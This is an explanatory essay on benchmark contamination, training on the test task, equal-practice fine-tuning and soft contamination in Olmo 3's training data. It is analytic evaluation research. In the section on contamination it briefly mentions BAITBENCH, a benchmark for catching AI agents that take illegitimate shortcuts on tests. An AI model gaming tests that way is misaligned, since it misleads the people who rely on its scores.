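# Does web-scale training data make most AI tests in-distribution?

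## What it means for a test to be in-distribution

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next word in a text. Its developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions on an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. They then test it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Because the training text is so large, almost any test question may resemble something in it. A high score could mean that the model can work out new problems, or that the training data already contained the problem, a similar one, or all the pieces of its solution.

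Researchers call a test item *in-distribution* if it could have come from the process that produced the training data, and *out-of-distribution* otherwise. Both terms come from a theory about much simpler learning programs.

### The same-distribution assumption

In machine learning, a developer divides the available data into a training set, from which the program learns, and a test set, kept aside for measurement. This guards against mistaking memorization for learning. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in *Understanding Machine Learning*, describe a spam filter that stores every e-mail its user has marked as spam and looks up each new message in the store. That filter makes no mistakes on old mail but lets through any spam it has not stored. A better filter picks out the words that tend to appear in spam and looks for them in new messages. It shows some *generalization*, which means correct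 performance on items that differ from those in the training set. Generalization is a matter of degree, since the new items can differ a little or a lot.

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) assumes that a learner's examples are drawn at random from a fixed distribution D, which the learner does not know. A class of concepts is learnable if, in reasonable time and with probability at least 1 − 1/h, the learner finds a rule that gives no false positives and whose misses have a total probability of at most 1/h under D. Errors are therefore measured on the same distribution that supplies the examples. The number h can be as high as one likes, but a higher h requires more computation.

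Valiant illustrates the idea with an urn that holds a vast number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions. He proves that, with probability above 1 − 1/h, the types found in 2h(S + ln h) random draws account for all but 1/h of the marbles. With ten types and h = 100, about 2,900 draws give more than 99 percent confidence that the types found account for 99 percent of the marbles. The result applies only to the urn that was sampled. Even there, the learner can miss rare types entirely, as long as they make up no more than 1/h of the marbles in total.

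Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write $P_{tr}(X,Y)$ for the distribution of training inputs and their right answers, and $P_{te}(X,Y)$ for that of the test. If the two are equal, the test is in-distribution, and a program that does well on enough training data should do well on it. If they differ, a program trained by the standard method may fail badly. Arjovsky (2021), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a translation program that learns from United Nations documents. New UN documents are in-distribution for it, but requests from ordinary users are not, because their phrasing is colloquial and their sentence lengths differ. Arjovsky adds that nobody can solve the out-of-distribution problem without some assumption about how the test relates to the training data. The program may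 still do well on user requests, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

### Why nobody can write down the training distribution

A language model's training has two main parts. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text from a broad collection of sources. In *post-training*, it learns from instructions, demonstrations and tasks that reward success. Developers create some of this material specifically for training. For instance, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for models that operate a computer through its command line.

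Sorting test items into in-distribution and out-of-distribution requires knowing $P_{tr}$ for this mixture of web text and commissioned data, and outsiders usually cannot get even a fair sample of that data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that pretraining data is often only partly observable or not observable at all, especially for proprietary models. They also point out that each stage of training has its own distribution. A coding request in an odd format may resemble the pretraining data but not the data used to teach the model to follow instructions. If the model fails on that request, the cause is not a lack of coding knowledge. An item can therefore be called in-distribution only relative to a particular stage of training.

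Even if developers disclosed all their training data, it would still be hard to say whether a test is in-distribution. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) argues against assuming that data about the social world comes from one true distribution, and asks in what sense new data must be "similar" to old data for a prediction to be justified. The argument applies to web-scale training data, which developers assembled by choosing what to collect, filter out and commission, rather than by sampling at random from a fixed distribution. They can also change those choices after looking at a benchmark.

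The test distribution is also loosely defined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a language-model benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges, and counts the interaction protocol as part of the target. The test also includes the *harness*, the software that feeds the model inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions, so the same question in a different harness can be a different test.

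Yu and colleagues call the evaluation of strongly pretrained models a fundamental open problem, and it affects image models trained on web data too. One way around it is to use a small, controlled setting. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) starts from a corpus of simple machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors, then adds errors to a chosen share of the words. For a model trained from scratch on the clean stories, the errors are out-of-distribution beyond reasonable dispute. However, this is a toy model, and no one can do the same to a commercial model that has already been trained.

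Most of the debate therefore uses a looser notion, *coverage*, meaning the extent to which the training data contains material similar enough to a task to help solve it.

### Three claims about a good score

A school book might ask when two trains will meet if they leave stations 300 kilometres apart at noon and travel towards each other, one at 70 kilometres an hour and the other at 80. The gap shrinks by 150 kilometres an hour, so they meet after two hours. If a model gets this right and someone credits the training data, that person could mean several things, which need different evidence.

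**The item claim** is that the training data contained the test problem itself or its answer. This is usually called *contamination*. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for catching AI agents that take illegitimate shortcuts, collects the known routes from earlier research. Test data can enter a training set directly, paraphrases can get through a filter that compares strings of characters, and a dataset derived from the benchmark can bring in its content without any matching string. Rewording makes it hard to decide what counts under the item claim, because a training item may be a *semantic duplicate*, which is worded differently from the test item but is enough to teach its solution.

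One direct way to check this claim is to search the training data. The developers of the 1,535 command-line tasks compared them with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Outsiders who cannot search the data can write new items of the same kind and see whether scores drop. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* reports such a comparison on GSM8K, a public set of grade-school mathematics problems. Several models, including Mixtral 8x22B-Instruct and Gemma 7B, scored up to 10 percent higher on GSM8K than on similar problems that the researchers had assembled. Those models are now old, and their training data may have held the GSM8K items or just many problems in the same style. But the models kept most of their score on the alternative set, and leaked GSM8K items do not easily explain that.

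The **practice claim** is that the training data contained many problems like the one in the test, such as other problems about meeting trains, but not that exact problem. A developer who notices that a benchmark has many travel problems can commission a thousand new ones for training. This is *training on the test task*, which means using knowledge of the kind of task in a test when training, without using the test's own items. The practice claim can be true even when a search finds no overlap between the training data and the test. Better evidence comes from giving every model the same practice before the test and seeing whether the differences between them shrink. Researchers can also check whether a gain on one benchmark carries over to related benchmarks. A gain that extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks is called *shallow generalization*.

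The **assembly claim** is that the training data contained neither the problem nor many like it, but did contain patterns from which the model could put a solution together. One proposed mechanism is the *template*, a stored solution pattern, such as "distance divided by the sum of the speeds", with gaps that the model fills from the question. Another is *approximate retrieval*, in which the model reconstructs an answer from patterns similar to the prompt instead of looking up an exact record. This claim covers the most tests and is the hardest to check, because the patterns may be anywhere in the data. A model's *memorization capacity*, the maximum number of bits of information about its training data that it can store, limits how many templates it could hold.

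Otherwise the evidence has to come from experiments in which researchers control what appears in the training and test tasks. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, has 24 groups, each with five training tasks and five test tasks. Its builders spread elementary rules over the training tasks and recombine them in the test tasks. They warn that if a training task shows the whole test procedure, improvement may only be template reuse. If the training and test tasks have nothing in common, a lack of improvement does not show that the agent cannot learn.

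*Connecting the Dots* (2024), an older experiment, controlled only the last stage of training. It fine-tuned a chat model on pairs of numbers x and f(x). The model could then write out a definition of f, combine f with other operations and compute its inverse, although the fine-tuning data contained no examples of the test questions. However, the pretraining data may well have contained many worked examples of writing down functions, so the result is consistent with the assembly claim.

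### Two trains at four distances

The train problem can move away from its original in steps, and the status of the new item changes on the way.

| Distance from training | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Stations 300 km apart, trains at 70 and 80 km/h | 2 hours |
| New numbers | Stations 420 km apart, trains at 60 and 80 km/h | 3 hours |
| New story | Two typists share a 300-page manuscript; one types 7 pages an hour, the other 8 | 20 hours |
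| New combination | The original trains, but each has an independent one-in-two chance of leaving an hour late; how long after noon do they meet, on average? | 2.5 hours |
| Changed rule | In an invented world, the gap between approaching trains shrinks at the speed of the faster train alone | 3 hours 45 minutes |

A familiar problem with new numbers is in-distribution, because textbook writers choose numbers freely and the process that produced the problem with 300 kilometres could also have produced one with 420. The only complication is range. If speeds in the training data run from 40 to 200 kilometres an hour, a problem about a train at 95 requires *interpolation*, which is prediction between known examples, while one about a train at four million requires *extrapolation*, which is prediction beyond them.

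The typist problem is nearly as easy to classify. It would be out-of-distribution if the training process produced only train problems, but for a model trained on the web, it is more natural to define the process as one that produces school arithmetic, which includes the typist problem. The train problem could even count as a semantic duplicate of it, since the same division solves both.

People disagree about whether the problem with the late trains is in-distribution. The trains meet after 2 hours if both leave on time, 3 hours if both are late, 2 hours 28 minutes if only the slower one is late, and 2 hours 32 minutes if only the faster one is. These four cases are equally likely, so the average is two and a half hours. Meeting trains and coin-toss averages are both common in school mathematics, but nobody outside the developer can say whether the two were ever combined this way in the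 training data.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) would count the train problem as covered if the model can split it into common tasks. Its example is a request to multiply 132 by 832 and name the capital of Bolivia. But the two parts of that request don't affect each other. In the train problem, a delay changes how much track remains when the second train sets off, so the solver has to redo the meeting calculation for each case. Someone who thinks combining the tasks is the hard part will call a correct answer generalization. *GDPevo* is closer to this view, since it treats success on recombined rules as a sign of learning.

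Both sides can agree that the training data contained the parts of the solution but not the whole, and still label the item differently. Even with full access to the training text, they would have to decide how much of the solution must appear in one piece before the problem counts as practised.

Changing a rule makes the contrast clearer, because the old template then gives a wrong answer, two hours. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* makes the same point with chess and "chmess", a version of chess with altered rules. It predicts, without measurements, that a typical person will be somewhat better at chess than at chmess, and that a typical language model will be far better at chess. Although most people would call the invented rule out-of-distribution, the web has plenty of puzzles that begin with "suppose that".

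### The positions, and why the answer matters

The coverage view holds that models succeed mainly where their training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* makes the stronger claim that they succeed "if and only if" it does. The generalization view holds that models learn procedures that carry over to tasks unlike those in their training data. A third position is that coverage and generalization can't be cleanly separated, so there may be no answer to which one produced a given success. Many writers take intermediate positions. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) rejects both the view that models parrot likely text and the view that reasoning emerges with scale. *Against LLM Reductionism* disputes the claim that models only match patterns, but grants that it is "not entirely wrong".

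*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* compares models to students who prepared unequally for an exam, where a weaker student may score higher simply by cramming more. This may not matter to an employer whose work looks just like the exam, but it should matter a good deal if the work is unusual, because the score is then weak evidence of performance on the job.

Forecasters face the same question. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* contrasts two views from 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected further scaling to bring current systems to human level, and found it strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzle benchmark, held that the approach behind language models could not produce general reasoning, and that the models only seem to reason because their training data contains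 so many problems. If models succeed mainly because their training data covers the problems they face, progress in a field should depend on someone collecting or commissioning data for it. Models that succeed mainly by generalizing should also improve at work for which nobody prepared them.

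## How practice on a test's kind of task changes model comparisons

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) introduced the term "training on the test task" and measured how much such practice affects comparisons between models. Their experiments are the most direct evidence for the practice claim, which is that a good score comes from training on many similar problems.

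"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" does not regard practice on a test's kind of task as cheating. Predicting the next word of a web page differs from answering exam questions, and a lot of ordinary research tries to close that gap. The paper assumes the practice is acceptable or at least unavoidable, since outsiders cannot reliably detect it and developers compete on scores. It compares the practice to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, but the organisers did not forbid this, and athletes came to see it as a good way to train. Unequal practice still confounds comparisons between models, because scores alone cannot show whether the higher-scoring model is more capable or only better prepared.

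Practice can get into the training data in several ways. The developers of the Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo models put instruction data, meaning example requests with good responses, into pretraining. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining datasets to look more like question answering. The route is less obvious for Gemma and Llama 3, whose developers tried different mixtures of data and used benchmark results to choose among them. A mixture that happens to contain many practice questions is more likely to be chosen, even if nobody wrote them for that purpose.

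*Training on the Test Task* counts all of these as practice. A later project, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), openly selected data for its resemblance to benchmarks. The researchers used a small classifier to predict which documents in a huge collection were most similar to benchmark examples, and by default kept only the top-scoring 10 percent of the text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that many datasets owe part of their reputation for high quality to containing more text that resembles benchmark examples.

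### The gap between older and newer models

The study covers 56 *base models*, which have had pretraining but no separate post-training. They have between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers tested them on the GSM8K mathematics problems and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. They divided the models at November 2023 because the practices described above began to appear in technical reports in late 2023.

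Newer models may also be better because their developers used more computation to train them, so the researchers controlled for *pretraining compute*, the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining. They estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (word fragments). Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 8B has only 8 billion parameters but trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its total is similar, at about 7.2 × 10²³.

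They then fitted this equation to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \cdot \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

- $A$ is the model's accuracy on the benchmark, from 0 to 1.
- $C$ is its pretraining compute.
- $c_e$ is the "point of emergence", the level of log compute below which extra compute does not help.
- $\alpha$ is the slope, or how much accuracy rises with log compute above that point.
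- $N$ is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
- $\theta$ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute.
- $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU.
- $\varepsilon$ is noise, meaning whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

For example, using base-10 logarithms, let $c_e$ be 22, which is about where the older models began to beat chance on MMLU, and let the slope $\alpha$ be 0.2, a value made up for illustration. An older model with 10²³ operations should then score 0.2 × (23 − 22) + 0.25 = 0.45. A newer model with the same compute should score higher by $\theta$, which was estimated at 0.073 for MMLU, giving about 0.52. To match that score through compute alone, the older model would need its log compute to rise by 0.073 / 0.2 = 0.365, or about 2.3 times as many operations.

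On GSM8K the estimated gap was 19.1 percentage points. Both gaps were statistically significant, and the equation explained more than 90 percent of the variation in scores on each benchmark. Taken at face value, these results would suggest that developers had become much better at turning compute into ability.

The researchers then gave every model the same practice. For MMLU, they fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 examples of mathematical reasoning. Each model was trained on the data three times and then tested again. The gap on each benchmark shrank to about half a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the practice, and some that had been guessing at random improved by more than ten points. Newer models gained relatively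 little, presumably because they had already had similar practice.

The researchers checked whether fine-tuning settings that happened to suit older models had produced this result. They searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) for the newer models only, and the MMLU gap stayed at half a point. The findings also held when they moved the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024. They saw the same pattern in 36 chat and instruction-tuned models, though the initial gap was smaller.

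These findings are about differences between models with equal compute. Models with more compute still scored higher after the fine-tuning, so practice does not fully explain any model's score. We also cannot tell from the experiment what a model would score with no practice, because the adjustment gives every model plenty of it.

### Recreating the gap on purpose

If practice caused the gap, giving it to some older models and not to others should produce a similar one. The researchers copied each older model above a certain size and fine-tuned the copy on the practice data for a single pass. The fine-tuned copies beat the originals by slightly more than newer models had beaten older ones. The larger gap makes sense because every copy had practised, whereas some of the newer models may not have. Further fine-tuning of both groups removed the difference between them.

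| Comparison at equal compute | MMLU gap | GSM8K gap | Gaps after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 points | 19.1 points | About 0.5 points on each |
| Older models with practice over the same models without | 8.6 points | 22.3 points | About 0.6 points on each |
| Models trained on English and Chinese over those trained mainly on English | 9 points | 12 points | Small, not significant |

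A classifier trained to tell older models from newer ones by their compute and score was right 73.9 percent of the time on GSM8K. Its accuracy fell to 52.5 percent, barely better than chance, after the older models were trained on 64,000 practice examples.

The table's last row comes from a robustness check that compares models trained on both languages with models trained mainly on English. This division differs from the one by date, because some older models trained on both languages and some newer ones mainly on English. Practice closed this gap too, which the researchers count as support for their explanation. But we would also see this if heavy fine-tuning removed differences between models of equal compute, whatever their cause.

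In their other check, the researchers changed the test format instead of the models. They used ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions unrelated to François Chollet's ARC puzzles (ARC-AGI), and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Both normally use *cloze* scoring, in which the model sees no list of options and its choice is the possible answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. With this scoring, newer models had no significant advantage on either benchmark. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as in MMLU, newer models did better by about the same margin as on MMLU. Fine-tuning on the multiple-choice questions removed this advantage.

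Conversely, scoring MMLU itself with the cloze method made the advantage of newer models small and insignificant. So newer models seem to have been better at multiple-choice tests without knowing much more about the subjects. I find this the paper's most convincing result because it involves no fine-tuning.

This result also counts against contamination as the main cause. If newer models had memorized the answers to ARC Challenge questions, they should have had an advantage under cloze scoring too. The organisers of a public leaderboard chose GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with restricted access, and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark that was very new at the time, partly because models were unlikely to have trained on them. Newer models still did better on both at equal compute, and the multiple-choice practice removed the difference. Even when test items are secret, developers can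 train models on similar questions.

### Rankings and apparent progress

Moritz Hardt, one of the paper's authors, also wrote the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. According to the bookseller Agenda Bookshop's description, he considers rankings of models to be the main scientific product of benchmarks, more than the measurement of any single model. If so, unequal practice seriously reduces the value of benchmarks. Giving the 56 models equal practice moved them by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one of them by 21. In the MMLU ranking, the average move was 4.8 places and the largest was 16.

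The adjustment also changed how whole families of models compared. Before it, Qwen 1.5, which had instruction data in its pretraining, looked better than Llama 2 and Pythia at every level of compute, and the Pythia models did no better than chance. After it, all three families followed much the same curve of score against compute. The best score available for each amount of compute had risen since November 2023, but the adjustment cut that improvement to about a sixth of its original size. Models did still become more efficient to run, since Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B and takes much less compute to run.

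In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) made equal practice into a general method of testing. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, using that benchmark's training data, and measured how well the benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ was 0.52 without fine-tuning and 0.76 with it. Leaving ties aside, this means that two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order 76 percent of the time without fine-tuning and 88 percent with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

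After equal practice, a single underlying factor accounted for 86 percent of the variation in models' scores, up from 70 percent, and that factor rose with pretraining compute. Among these models, then, many of the separate talents that researchers often infer from conflicting rankings, such as mathematics or reading, may have been differences in preparation. The models all had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, so I would not assume that the same holds for, say, large models that write software.

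### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some benchmarks, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain scale, and then improve quickly. Researchers call abilities that appear this way *emergent*, because nobody could have predicted them from the scores of smaller models. Forecasters worry that the next scale-up might bring an ability no one has prepared for.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that fine-tuning the older models lowered the point of emergence, $c_e$. On MMLU, it fell from about 10²² operations, the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, to about 6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000 practice examples, the scale of a Pythia model with 410 million. Accuracy also rose more smoothly with compute. A straight line relating accuracy to log compute explained 63 percent of the variation before practice and 95 percent after. GSM8K showed a similar pattern.

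Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier proposed instead that emergence is mostly an effect of the measure. Accuracy counts only right answers, so a model's gradual progress toward them can look like a jump. They suggested the Brier score, which changes gradually because it depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the answers. But on MMLU, the jump remained with the Brier score, while cloze scoring gave a smoother curve without any fine-tuning. At least on multiple-choice tests, then, part of what emerges at scale seems to be the skill of picking from a list of options, which larger models acquire from general training data and smaller ones can learn from practice.

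This makes emergence less mysterious, but I don't think it makes emergence harmless. If a little practice can move an ability from "absent" to "present", a low score from an unpractised model is poor evidence that the model can't gain the ability.

### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or install one?

The objection to this whole approach is that fine-tuning changes the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose newer models really had become better at mathematics, and older models then learned the same mathematics from the 600,000 practice examples. The gap would vanish just as it did, because the researchers had erased a real difference.

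In an appendix, they state what one has to assume to read the results causally. They suppose that a model's date affects both its compute and its amount of task practice, that compute may also affect practice, and that all three affect accuracy. Nobody can observe the amount of practice directly. Fine-tuning serves as an intervention that sets it to the same level for every model, which Judea Pearl's notation for causal reasoning writes as do(T = t). This requires several things:

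- Fine-tuning after pretraining has to work much like practice during pretraining. The classifier's failure to tell practised older models from newer ones is some evidence for this.
- Practice has to *saturate*, so that beyond some point more of it makes no difference, and the fine-tuning has to reach that point. Otherwise models that had practised before would still be ahead.
- Apart from the curve for compute, the effects have to be linear. A given amount of practice must add the same number of points to any model's score.

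On these assumptions, practice accounts for 7.1 points of the newer models' advantage on MMLU and 16.8 points on GSM8K. Everything else accounts for an estimated −0.4 and 0.0 points. But the standard error of the 0.0 estimate for GSM8K is 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a real difference of about six points in either direction. The support for saturation is also weak. The researchers infer it from the older models catching up with the newer ones, but we would expect the same result if fine-tuning had taught them the ability they lacked.

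On MMLU, I think the fine-tuning probably revealed knowledge that the older models already had. MMLU tests factual knowledge, and practice questions from other benchmarks are unlikely to supply many of the facts it needs, unless some are semantic duplicates of its items. For the Pythia models, three passes through that data came to only about 0.03 percent as much text as they had seen in pretraining. The cloze result also supports this interpretation. GSM8K has no similar cross-check, and 600,000 examples of mathematical reasoning could well teach methods as well as a format.

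Some gaps remained after practice. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, practice reduced the advantage of newer models by only 19 percent, and on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark by 33 percent. The researchers suggest that the practice data was not close enough to these tests, since most of its questions had four options. When they cut MMLU-Pro down to four options, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. That supports their explanation, but newer models may still have been somewhat better at these harder tests.

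Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a measurement taken before fine-tuning could predict the results after it. They collected texts from 2025, after every model in the study had been released, and measured how well each model predicted them. For base models, the ranking on this measure agreed well with the later benchmark rankings, with an average τ of 0.78, so the practice did not create the later order. For instruction-tuned models the average was only 0.51, which the researchers attributed to instruction tuning making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

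Proponents of train-before-test say it measures a model's "potential", or what it can achieve after adaptation. I think this description is right and partly resolves the dispute. A model might have high potential because it already has the ability or because it learns quickly from examples, and the method counts both.

### Practice with almost no answers

One way to tell whether practice reveals an ability the model already has or teaches it a new one is to give practice that contains very little information about how to solve the problems. Wang and Heckel (2026) did this in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. They first trained each model on a single problem with its correct answer, mainly to teach it the format. They then trained it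 on the benchmark's own questions without the answers. The model attempted each question 32 times, and its most common answer counted as correct.

This method makes a model give its most common answer more consistently. Because it adds no correct answers from outside, it helps only if the model's most common answer is often right. When the researchers trained models on half of MATH500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, the models did almost as well on the other half, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on training on the test questions themselves.

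They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math, a base model for mathematics, and to versions of it that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning or worked solutions. These versions are closer to today's reasoning models than anything in the 2025 study. In published results for the 7-billion-parameter size, the further-trained versions beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After all the models were given the same practice, most of that advantage disappeared, and the base model did better than several of the further-trained versions.

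In an extreme case, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had a published score of 0.6 percent on MATH500, while a version trained by reinforcement learning had 50.0 percent. After the practice, the first model scored 40.5 percent and the reinforcement-trained version scored 46.3 percent, apparently a decline. The first model had only one worked answer and its own votes to learn from, so it must already have been able to solve many of the problems. The size of the original gap is less certain, because the "before" scores came from other papers, which may have used different test conditions.

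DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the outputs of a much stronger model, kept its advantage after the practice. This adjustment therefore doesn't remove every difference between models, so it is informative when a difference does disappear. The result also suggests that extra training can add lasting ability when it supplies solutions the model could not have found by itself. But these experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters, and they don't establish what much longer reinforcement learning does for the largest models.

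Wang and Heckel also found that the original adjustment's results depend on the choice of practice material. They fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of worked solutions, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. The choice can therefore matter as much as the differences the adjustment is supposed to remove. It may matter less with hundreds of thousands of examples, as in the 2025 study, but they did not test this. Results from their own method varied by less than one point when they changed the single solved problem. But that method suits only tasks where a majority vote makes sense, which excludes writing code.

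They also tried the practice on a medical diagnosis benchmark that has no training set. Gemma-3-1B, a small general model, scored 21.9 percent at first, which is worse than guessing, and 42.3 percent after the practice. Unequal practice can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. The first score still matters to a hospital that will use a model without fine-tuning it, while the second matters more to one that plans to fine-tune. For many leading commercial models, outsiders may only be able to get the first score, because some providers do not make fine-tuning easy.

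## How reworded test content raises scores

The experiments with equal practice measure how extra preparation changes a score, but not how much of that preparation ordinary training data already contains. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the fully public training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of test items, which they call *soft* contamination. They then fine-tuned models on such duplicates to measure the effect on scores.

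### Searching Olmo 3's training data

The search mainly covered two sets of programming problems. MBPP has 257 short Python tasks that a beginner could solve, and CodeForces has 468 problems from programming competitions. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They took all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1 percent of its pretraining data, sampling each source in proportion to its size.
2. They ran every text and every test item through an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector). Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
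3. They ranked the training texts by their *cosine similarity* to each test item, $\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$. This is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. From the closest 0.1 percent in each dataset, they took either the top 100 texts or a random 100, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each one was a semantic duplicate of the test item.

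*soft contamination*, a web version of the paper, adds that a stronger Gemini model re-examined the pairs the first model had accepted, and that the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the judge.

Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate among its 100 closest texts, as did 75.9 percent of the CodeForces problems. The single closest text was a duplicate for 28.4 percent of the CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate. The search covered only 1 percent of the pretraining data, so a full search would probably find more duplicates.

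The hand check suggests that the judge misses duplicates more often than it wrongly reports them. On CodeForces, it rejected about 30 percent of the pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem, and it accepted none of the unrelated pairs. But a problem counts as having a duplicate if the judge accepts any of its 100 pairs. If the judge wrongly accepted 1 percent of pairs, then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent, of problems would seem to have a duplicate even if none did. A hand check of a few dozen pairs can't rule out an error rate that low. The second Gemini pass reduces this concern, and the MBPP result is safer because about 40 percent of the closest 0.1 percent of texts were duplicates.

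The search also found exact copies of test questions in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. These included at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, what they drink and so on. Olmo 3's developers reported a score on this test. The score rose from 28.4 to 32.9 percent during the reinforcement-learning stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably explain the rise. But it had already risen from 18 to 28.4 percent in the previous stage, where they found no duplicates of either kind, so something else must have caused that larger improvement.

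### What counted as a duplicate

One MBPP task is to find the largest amount by which 0s outnumber 1s in any unbroken stretch of a string of 0s and 1s. The matching task in the training data is to find the largest sum of any unbroken stretch in a list of numbers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first task becomes a case of the second. Both solutions go through the input once, keep a running total and restart it when it becomes unfavourable.

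The judge classified this as a semantic duplicate, which is defensible. But a programmer who knew only the second task would still have to think of turning the 0s and 1s into +1s and −1s, which may well be the hardest step.

This pair isn't unusual. The researchers had a language model sort 2,350 pairs by form. In 63 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 43 percent of the MBPP pairs, the two texts stated different problems that the same algorithm solves. Near-verbatim restatements and ordinary paraphrases together made up 25 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 22 percent of the MBPP pairs. The final check for CodeForces used a generous standard, in which the judge decided whether the training problem gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem.

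Many of the pairs fit the practice claim better than the item claim, so the 76 percent figure does not mean that three quarters of the problems were in the training data in other words. Counting only rewordings as duplicates would give a much lower figure, though someone who thinks that knowing the algorithm is most of what it takes to solve a problem would accept the one reported.

A duplicate doesn't always include a correct solution. One MBPP task asks for the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a short function in C or a closely related language. The function multiplies by 4/3, but in those languages dividing the whole number 4 by 3 gives 1, so the result is a quarter too small. A model could still learn from this text what the task is and roughly how to do it.

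### Why standard filters miss these texts

Developers usually remove test items from training data by looking for shared *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words or word fragments. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical rule, which drops a training document if it contains at least 30 percent of the distinct 13-grams in any test item. This catches exact and lightly edited copies. But a paraphrase of the train problem from the first section might not share any 13-grams with the original, and a Chinese translation would share none.

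Spiesberger and colleagues compared several measures of similarity on semantic duplicates they had generated. Embedding similarity usually identified the duplicate pairs better than measures of shared wording, including short n-gram overlap. They also reviewed the published procedures for nine models, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method the developers named compares strings of text, though Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a semantic filter without describing it.

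A clean result from such a filter is therefore weak evidence that the data contains no reworded test questions. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes a collection of 159.6 million machine-written documents, of which an n-gram overlap check flagged only 17 as contaminated. The paper concludes that leakage was negligible and that its benchmark scores are trustworthy. The first conclusion holds for near-verbatim copies, but a model that writes training documents can easily restate a test question it has seen. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other material that survives the removal of exact copies, such as fragments of solutions and discussions of a problem.

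Filtering by embedding similarity alone is not reliable either. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, only 60 to 85 percent were duplicates, so a fixed threshold would discard some harmless text and keep some duplicates. The researchers got better results by fine-tuning two small models on the judge's labels. On held-out pairs, about 97 percent of those the classifiers flagged were duplicates by the judge's labels, and the classifiers found 84 percent of the duplicates for CodeForces and 89 percent for MBPP.

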